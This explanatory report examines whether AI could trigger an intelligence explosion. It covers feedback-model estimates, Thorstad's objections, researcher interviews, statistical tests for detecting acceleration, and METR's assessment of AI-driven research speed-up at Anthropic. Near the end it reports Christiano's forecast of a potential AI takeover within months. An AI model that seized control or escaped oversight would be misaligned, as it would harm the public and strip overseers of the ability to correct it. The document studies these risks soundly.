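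Several sectors together can sustain accelerating progress even when one alone could not. Suppose that a 10% improvement in software leads to a further 7% in software and 4% in chips, and that a 10% improvement in chips leads to a further 7% in chips and 4% in software. In either field alone, successive gains would shrink from 10% to 7% to 4.9% and so on. With both, a 10% gain in each leads to 11% in each, then 12.1%. An r below 1 for software therefore does not rule out an intelligence explosion, although one that depended on chips would have to wait for factories to be built.

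In a simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues get a mathematical singularity within six years if AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The 5% is a modest assumption, but full automation of software research is a large one, because its timing is what is most in doubt. The result therefore doesn't predict a singularity by 2032. Because the simulated path ends in a mathematical singularity, Ord's argument also applies, and the last part of the path is the least believable.

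The same paper considers tasks that resist automation. If people have to do a tenth of the work at their usual speed, research can go at most ten times as fast, however fast machines do the rest. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough, because the share of work left to people keeps shrinking. They do not show that AI will meet this condition. Chan and colleagues cite the result as indirect evidence, and add that there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow research.

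Several of these works share authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the papers were independent. Davidson co-wrote Forethought's estimates, the six-year model and the paper by Chan and colleagues. The economist Anton Korinek, who also works with Anthropic, co-wrote the last two.

### Thorstad's burden of proof

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks none of this meets the standard that such a claim requires. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he takes the hypothesis to be that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds ours by orders of magnitude. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level, but he objects to the claim about growth. He argues that sustained growth of this kind is rare, so the claim starts with a low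 probability and its defenders need a lot of strong evidence to raise it. Showing that such growth is possible, or that a few considerations point towards it, is not enough.

He stresses the word "sustained", and one of his examples is the failed population hyperbola of 1960. Slower growth would not be enough for an explosion either, because intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty years to increase a thousandfold.

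Thorstad includes bottlenecks and diminishing returns among his reasons for doubt. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while the growth of crop yields fell by 15%. His most relevant example is Moore's law, which continued from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry made up for an eighteenfold fall in researcher productivity.

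In the model, however, this last example supports the other side. If chip performance doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times over those 43 years, while the eighteenfold rise in research effort amounts to just over four doublings. The ratio is about 5, far above the threshold of 1. Ideas got harder to find, but chips improved much faster than the difficulty grew, so chips that could have done their own research would have had more than enough capacity to keep up. The figure is too high for a direct comparison with software, because the research effort behind it includes equipment as well as labour. Still, falling research productivity alone is not evidence against an explosion, because every model in this debate already includes it as β and the disagreement is over the size of β.

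Chalmers's argument depends on his proportionality thesis rather than on trends. The feedback model makes that thesis measurable. It holds if r is at least 1, while his example of diminishing returns, in which each gain is half the one before, corresponds roughly to an r of 0.5. Thorstad replies that Chalmers does not give enough support for the growth he assumes. Thorstad is right that more support is needed, since an argument made without data cannot establish the value of r. But Chalmers himself listed diminishing returns as a way his thesis could fail, so the two disagree less about the logic than about what to believe before r is measured.

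Thorstad's demand for strong evidence is also easier to meet for a smaller claim. The forecast in the September 2026 paper requires λ and β to stay close to their estimated values, with r at about 1.39, for nine doublings, after which progress is ten times as fast. It does not require machines that surpass people as far as people surpass mice. Sceptics need evidence too. Thorstad writes that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial". That may be defensible for the version he attacks, but an interval of 0.73 to 2.09 for r does not justify confidence that r is below 1.

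### Who expects an explosion

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at a leading AI company, nine were at universities, and the rest were at other firms and non-profits. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described the same gradual route, in which AI first becomes very good at programming, then takes over parts of research, and finally runs the whole cycle.

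They agreed much less about what comes afterwards. All but two were willing to discuss an intelligence explosion as a natural consequence of automated research, but they differed on when it might happen and how fast it would be. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at the leading companies. One company scientist defended the word "singularity" much as Vinge had, describing an event horizon past which he could not picture the world.

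Opinion did not divide neatly between the two groups on every question. A professor, for example, predicted that "the human will become the bottleneck" and that companies would do all they could to remove people from the process. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at research for their own use.

The interviews cannot show how common these views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25. They found many of the 25 through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, or through recommendations and personal contacts, so people who find the subject pointless are probably missing. They also told participants that an intelligence explosion means "exponential growth in AI capabilities" that eventually needs no human help. An explosion is usually faster than that under Thorstad's definition or in the model of Chan and colleagues,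 so a researcher could have accepted the interviewers' version and rejected the other two.

Company researchers may be more confident because they see more of the evidence, or because people who believe in fast progress are more likely to join these companies. Outsiders have no good way to tell which. According to Chan and colleagues, a better estimate of r would require figures on how AI companies divide their research spending among staff, computing for experiments and computing to run AI researchers. Only the companies have much of the data they want, and they propose that governments consider requiring companies to report it.

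## Recognising an explosion from data while it is under way

Better data from AI companies would help researchers estimate r, but might not show in time that an explosion had begun. Improvements to AI arrive irregularly, so a few in quick succession could mean that progress is accelerating or could just be luck. The feedback equation leaves out luck, so it gives a single blow-up date for any given parameter values, with no indication of how far off that date could be even if the equation were correct.

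*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) turns the equation into a random process. Software quality, A, stays constant for a random time and then rises by a fixed percentage. Improvements arrive at an average rate proportional to A^ε, where ε is λ − β, so they come faster as the software gets better if r is above 1. The calculations use an ε of 0.39 and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, both from Chan and colleagues, and also start once AI does all the research.

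The paper is an October 2026 preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. In its deliberately simple model, improvements are independent of one another and never make the software worse, ε stays constant, and there are no shortages of computing power or data. A long wait doesn't make the next improvement more likely to come soon. The size of an improvement can be set freely, because nobody has measured anything that corresponds to it. Li and colleagues call their numbers illustrations and warn that they "are not empirical forecasts of AI development".

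In this model, an explosion is certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise, so luck affects only when it happens.

### How much time is left

If each improvement doubles the quality of the software, each wait is on average 0.76 times as long as the one before. The remaining waits add up to an average of 4.2 times the current one, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 7.1 times.

| Current doubling time | Expected time left | 90% range |
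|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 19 months | 9.7 to 32 months |
| 1 month | 4.2 months | 2.1 to 7.1 months |

Between the first row and the second, the range narrows from 22 months to five, but in both rows the upper end is 3.3 times the lower end. Unlike storm forecasts, which improve as the storm gets closer, this forecast has the same relative uncertainty about the remaining time until the end, even if the forecaster knows every parameter exactly. This is because after each improvement, the rest of the process is a faster copy of the whole. The limit is milder than Vinge's wall, since the forecast never becomes useless. A forecaster who starts out unsure of r has a separate source of uncertainty, which can shrink as they learn about r along the way.

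A government that takes twelve months to put safeguards in place, and wants a 95% chance of finishing before the explosion, has to start while the doubling time is at least 5.6 months. The calculation begins at 4.5 months, so on these figures the government would have to start before AI had taken over the research. Li and colleagues suggest tying such plans to the current doubling time instead of a calendar date.

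The width of the range depends heavily on the size of the improvements. If each adds only 1%, the explosion comes after 15.5 to 17.9 months, because many short waits average out. If each multiplies quality by ten, the range is 7 to 57 months, and one slow improvement at the start can delay all the later ones. The chance of an explosion within a year also rises with the size of the improvements, from practically zero with 1% improvements to 14% with doublings and 20% with tenfold jumps. Chan and colleagues calculated 17 months for a tenfold speed-up, without giving a range. In this model, that figure is the average of nine random waits.

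### Uncertainty about r, and delays in deployment

The calculations so far have used a known value of r. Li and colleagues also tried a distribution for r that matches the widely cited interval of 0.73 to 2.09. Under this distribution, there is a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median wait for the explosion is about 17 months, but there is a 15% chance that the wait is more than five years and a 7% chance that it is more than ten.

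These late dates come from values of r just above 1. When improvements are small, the wait is 1/(εg), where g is the current growth rate, about 0.154 a month. An ε of 0.39 gives a wait of 17 months, 0.1 gives over five years, and 0.01 gives 54 years. Far into the future, doubling the period only halves the chance that the explosion is still to come, so the average wait is infinite even though every history with r above 1 ends in an explosion. An average date from such a model is therefore useless, and a forecaster should give the median and the chance that no explosion happens. On these figures, the overall chance of an explosion within five years of full automation is about 63%. The distribution for r was illustrative, and another with the same interval would give somewhat different numbers.

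The model also assumes that each improvement helps with research immediately. In practice, a company has to train, test and install new software first. Li and colleagues show that if this takes any fixed time, however short, there is no blow-up, which agrees with Ord's result about the time taken to go round the loop. Growth is still extremely fast. With a delay of three months and an r of 1.39, the number of doublings so far eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. A company that had reached ten doublings would have 20 about six months later and 40 after a year. Most people would call that an intelligence explosion, although it never reaches infinity. The proof covers only the case in which all the feedback passes through the delay, so it does not apply to an AI that also improves its own tools as it works.

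### Telling acceleration from steady growth

Li and colleagues then ask how soon someone watching the improvements could tell that they were accelerating. Their hypothetical observer compares two possibilities. In the first, improvements keep arriving at the same average rate, which is steady exponential growth. In the second, each improvement raises the rate by a known percentage. The observer records a preset number of waits between improvements and then decides which possibility is correct. The table shows how many improvements are needed to keep the chance of error to at most 5% in either direction, along with the results if progress really is accelerating.

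| Size of each improvement | Number needed | Average time to observe them | Total improvement by then | Average time left (90% range) | Share of expected duration left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 3.6-fold | 10.1 months (9.4 to 10.8) | 60% |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 17-fold | 5.6 months (4.4 to 6.9) | 33% |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 512-fold | 1.7 months (0.9 to 2.8) | 9% |
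| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 100,000-fold | 0.3 months (0.1 to 0.6) | 1% |

The observer notices the acceleration with more than half of the time left if progress comes in small steps, but if it comes in doublings, the observer is sure only after the tenfold speed-up that Chan and colleagues warn about, with less than two months left.

Smaller improvements let an observer recognise an explosion after less total progress, because evidence grows faster than the number of observations. Suppose each improvement raises the logarithm of the arrival rate by ℓ. After k improvements, the log rate of the accelerating process exceeds that of the steady one by kℓ, and the next wait adds evidence roughly proportional to the square of that difference. Over n waits, the total evidence grows like ℓ²n³, so the number of improvements needed is proportional to ℓ^(−2/3). If ℓ is a thousand times smaller, the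 observer needs a hundred times as many improvements, which together amount to a tenth as much progress.

This observer sees every improvement as it happens, and knows the original rate and exactly how strong the acceleration would be. Nobody watching real AI research has these advantages. Without knowing the original rate, the observer would probably need about 1.6 times as many improvements, though Li and colleagues have not proved this. For doublings that means 14 improvements, by which time only about 2% of the expected duration is left. If the acceleration could have any strength, no fixed number of observations is enough, because a very slight acceleration looks the same as none. The table also assumes a single decision at the end. Someone who tested for acceleration after every improvement would raise more false alarms unless they used a stricter standard.

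It isn't clear what to count as a new idea. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that one of its internal models had produced, grouped into 372 families of related results. A day later it withdrew three of them because of a sign error. An observer could reasonably count 722 new ideas, 719 or 372, even in mathematics, where computers can check many of the results.

The same theory gives a reason to want data from inside AI companies, because a summary of a record cannot contain more evidence than the record. Outsiders mostly see a new model every few months, which summarises the small improvements that researchers at the company can see as they happen.

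### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest anyone has come to such a test. METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their total effort at about two and a half people working full time. The staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

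METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. On METR's chart, which 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reproduces, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. METR estimates the ratio at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old pace.

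The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the data included three models that Anthropic had not released, which finished training between July and October. METR's ratio was higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR attributes the increase to these newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

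METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025 is sensibly wider than the confidence interval, which covers only one way of analysing the scores. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the ratio drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR offers two possible explanations for the drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration since, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' models.

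Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from choosing between these explanations, and METR says the public must rely on METR's judgement much more than is ideal. METR's team saw the full evidence and still disagreed about what it meant. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. That is a reasonable argument for secrecy, but it means companies have the most reason to hide the best evidence of an explosion.

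In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic's August report that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had set this threshold in advance, as the ordinary standards of forecasting require, but there was still a dispute over whether the models had crossed it, because people had to decide how to measure them.

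### A step or a curve

Even if Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, that isn't necessarily the start of an explosion. The pace may have risen once and stayed at its new level, perhaps because AI assistants removed one slow part of the work, or it may still be rising. METR compared the average rate before October 2025 with the average rate since, and either pattern could produce a ratio of 1.9.

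The choice between them greatly changes the forecast. Suppose progress kept to its old rate until October 2025 and then followed a hyperbola. The average rate over the following twelve months would determine when the hyperbola reaches infinity.

| Average rate since October 2025, compared with before | Blow-up date |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | Mid-2031 |
| 1.4 times | Autumn 2027 |
| 1.9 times | Early 2027 |
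| 2.8 times | November 2026 |

A single step up in October 2025 would fit each of these ratios just as well and would have no blow-up date. METR did not fit this hyperbola, and it would be a poor basis for a forecast because people still direct most of Anthropic's research. But it shows that a ratio between two averages can be consistent with almost any blow-up date, or with no blow-up.

To distinguish a step from a curve, a researcher would have to show that the pace rose within the past year. METR saw signs that some growth rates had increased further in recent months, and it lists this as one reason its estimate could be too low. The estimate could also be too low because more automation is on the way, or because the index has sometimes understated the growth in what models achieve in the real world. It could be too high if METR gave too little weight to causes other than AI, if progress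 on easily checked tasks is unusually fast, or if Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow.

The time an assessment takes is also a problem. METR needed eleven weeks for its assessment and published it a week later. In the random model with doubling-sized improvements, an observer who has just become sure of the acceleration has seven weeks left on average.

### Causes other than AI

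An acceleration is an intelligence explosion only if AI causes it. METR guesses that AI accounts for 80% of the current speed-up, but calls this guess very uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large part when the speed-up began in late 2025.

The most obvious alternative explanation is computing power. If a company trains each model with much more computing power than the last, its models can improve faster without any help from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power does not explain what happened at Anthropic, but 凤凰网 notes that the public version omits the evidence for this.

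*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after METR's January update, proposes a subtler version of this explanation. It estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and attributes the increase to reinforcement learning. Developers at first used only a small share of their computing for this kind of training, so they could expand it very quickly. A company that raises this share from 1% to 50% multiplies it fiftyfold without buying more computers, but it can't do so again. The post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share. Until then, the temporary boost looks like acceleration. METR had computing figures for several kinds of training at Anthropic, so it could probably allow for such a shift, but readers of the public report can't check whether it did.

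Revenue is a still less direct sign of acceleration. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first quarter of 2026, an annualised rate of 81 times. But some of that growth came from taking customers from competitors. Todd also points out that total AI revenue grows faster as Anthropic becomes a larger part of it. Suppose one company earns $9 billion and triples its revenue each year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 3.7 times in the first year, 4.9 times in the second and 6.9 times in the third, although neither company has accelerated. Todd suggests watching whether Anthropic keeps up its pace once it earns most of the industry's revenue and has less market share left to take.

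### What companies report about themselves

Much of the other evidence comes from the companies' own staff and models. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and an individual's speed-up is not the same as the whole company's. In May it had raised similar objections to an Anthropic staff survey, citing its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of judging such things accurately.

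Taken literally, the polls make an explosion seem less likely. If AI had multiplied research labour by 12 but only doubled the pace of progress, λ in the feedback model would be about 0.28. With β at 1.01, r would also be about 0.28, far below the threshold of 1. Chan and colleagues use a λ of 1.40, which implies that 12 times the labour would make progress 32 times as fast. At that λ, doubling the pace takes only about 1.6 times as much labour, so the employees would be overestimating the effect of AI about sevenfold. A shortage of computers for experiments could also explain the small gain, but that too would be evidence against a software explosion.

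Anthropic's own figures on automation are more systematic. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. Two data points are also far too few to determine the shape of the curve. If the share was 1% in February and 26% in August, an exponential reaches 90% in October 2026, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% does so in early 2027, and a straight line does so at the end of 2027. The exponential is probably already wrong, since Anthropic's staff told METR in the autumn that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people. Zvi quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and comes close to full automation by the end of that year.

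OpenAI reports that by mid-August, its coding agents were running for 3.1 working days for each day that a person worked. The tenth of its researchers who used the agents most went from using about $1,000 worth a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. These figures measure how much work OpenAI gives to AI, not how much faster its research goes. An agent that runs for three days may accomplish less than a person in one. Li and colleagues mention the figures but do not use them to estimate research labour or r. They add that OpenAI points to growing computing power and the need for human direction as complications.

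### Test scores and ordinary work

Public data show much less acceleration. In September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score on its own version of the index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If the whole field had doubled its pace in October 2025, as Anthropic seems to have done, the average over those two years would have been about 22 points a year. Zvi says that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could see one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress, but the unreleased models no longer fit that description.

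Companies have access to better models than the public does, so part of the difference between 1.9 and METR's figure of 1.4 for the wider set of models could be a delay of several months. Anthropic could also be catching up or pulling ahead while the field as a whole keeps to its old pace. An explosion at one company would be just as important, but a company can improve faster for a while by adopting methods that others already use. The 1.4 figure is therefore more relevant than the attention given to 1.9 suggests.

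Saturated tests can also hide faster progress. When researchers add harder tests, they have to judge how much harder the new ones are. A rise in the index depends partly on that judgement, and METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows how much the judgement matters.

Naam found that AI completes much shorter tasks in ordinary work than on benchmarks, and thinks real data from inside companies should replace test scores. But Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which has published less detail than OpenAI, while METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, so both could be right about the companies they studied.

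The two views could also both be right about the same company, because they are based on different measures. If unclear instructions and missing context are the main obstacles in ordinary work, a model's scores on well-specified tests can rise twice as fast as before without the model completing much longer tasks. METR is itself unsure how far the acceleration extends to less well-specified work. To compare the two views directly, Anthropic would have to publish the length of the tasks its models completed in ordinary work during the year in which their test scores began to rise faster. If those tasks lengthened much faster than before, Naam's interpretation would be doubtful. The ideal observer needs 6.6 months even in the easiest case in the table, longer than the five months OpenAI's data cover.

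### Patel's and Christiano's new forecasts

METR's report had a large effect on forecasters. Lifland and colleagues call it the biggest reason they moved their forecast for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher to 2027.

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would probably have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects it by 2030 and thinks it could plausibly arrive in 2027. He predicts that by then AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field. He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within a couple of months.

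Patel cites METR's findings, but his main argument is a comparison with mathematics. In 2023, AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which according to Patel took it 88 hours. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, has called the problem apparently settled but says its evaluation will take time. AI made this progress by persistently trying combinations of known ideas on well-defined problems. Patel thinks that AI research consists largely of such problems, because companies care more about making training efficient than about new theory. His example is the transformer, which his friend Sholto Douglas, a researcher, believes people could have invented two years earlier from existing ideas.

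Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI needs them to be useful in research, but it leaves out a difference between mathematics and AI research. A computer can often check a proof quickly, while testing a new training method takes experiments. Success in mathematics is therefore good evidence that AI can produce many promising ideas for AI research, but much weaker evidence about how fast a company could test them.

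Paul Christiano, who had defended continuous acceleration against Garfinkel, gave three days of talks in November about the situation and discussed it with Patel. According to Zvi, Christiano now predicts very rapid progress very soon, with a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months, and calls for a pause until alignment and security are much better. The date is near enough to test the forecast, but the test is weak because he predicts only a potential takeover, and a year without one would not show that it had been impossible.

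Zvi agrees with the direction of these revisions but thinks some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a serious possibility. He also considers the revisions overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same for months, and asks whether people are so sensitive to the exact points on one chart.

The published numbers support his complaint. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more. The Haiku 5.5 report gave 1.7, and METR estimated 1.9, with an interval that includes both earlier figures. The change was small and well within the margin of error. METR's more important contribution was its judgement, as an outsider, that computing power did not explain the acceleration and that AI probably caused most of it. Forecasters who moved their dates by several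 years because of the report were mostly trusting METR's reading of evidence they had not seen themselves.
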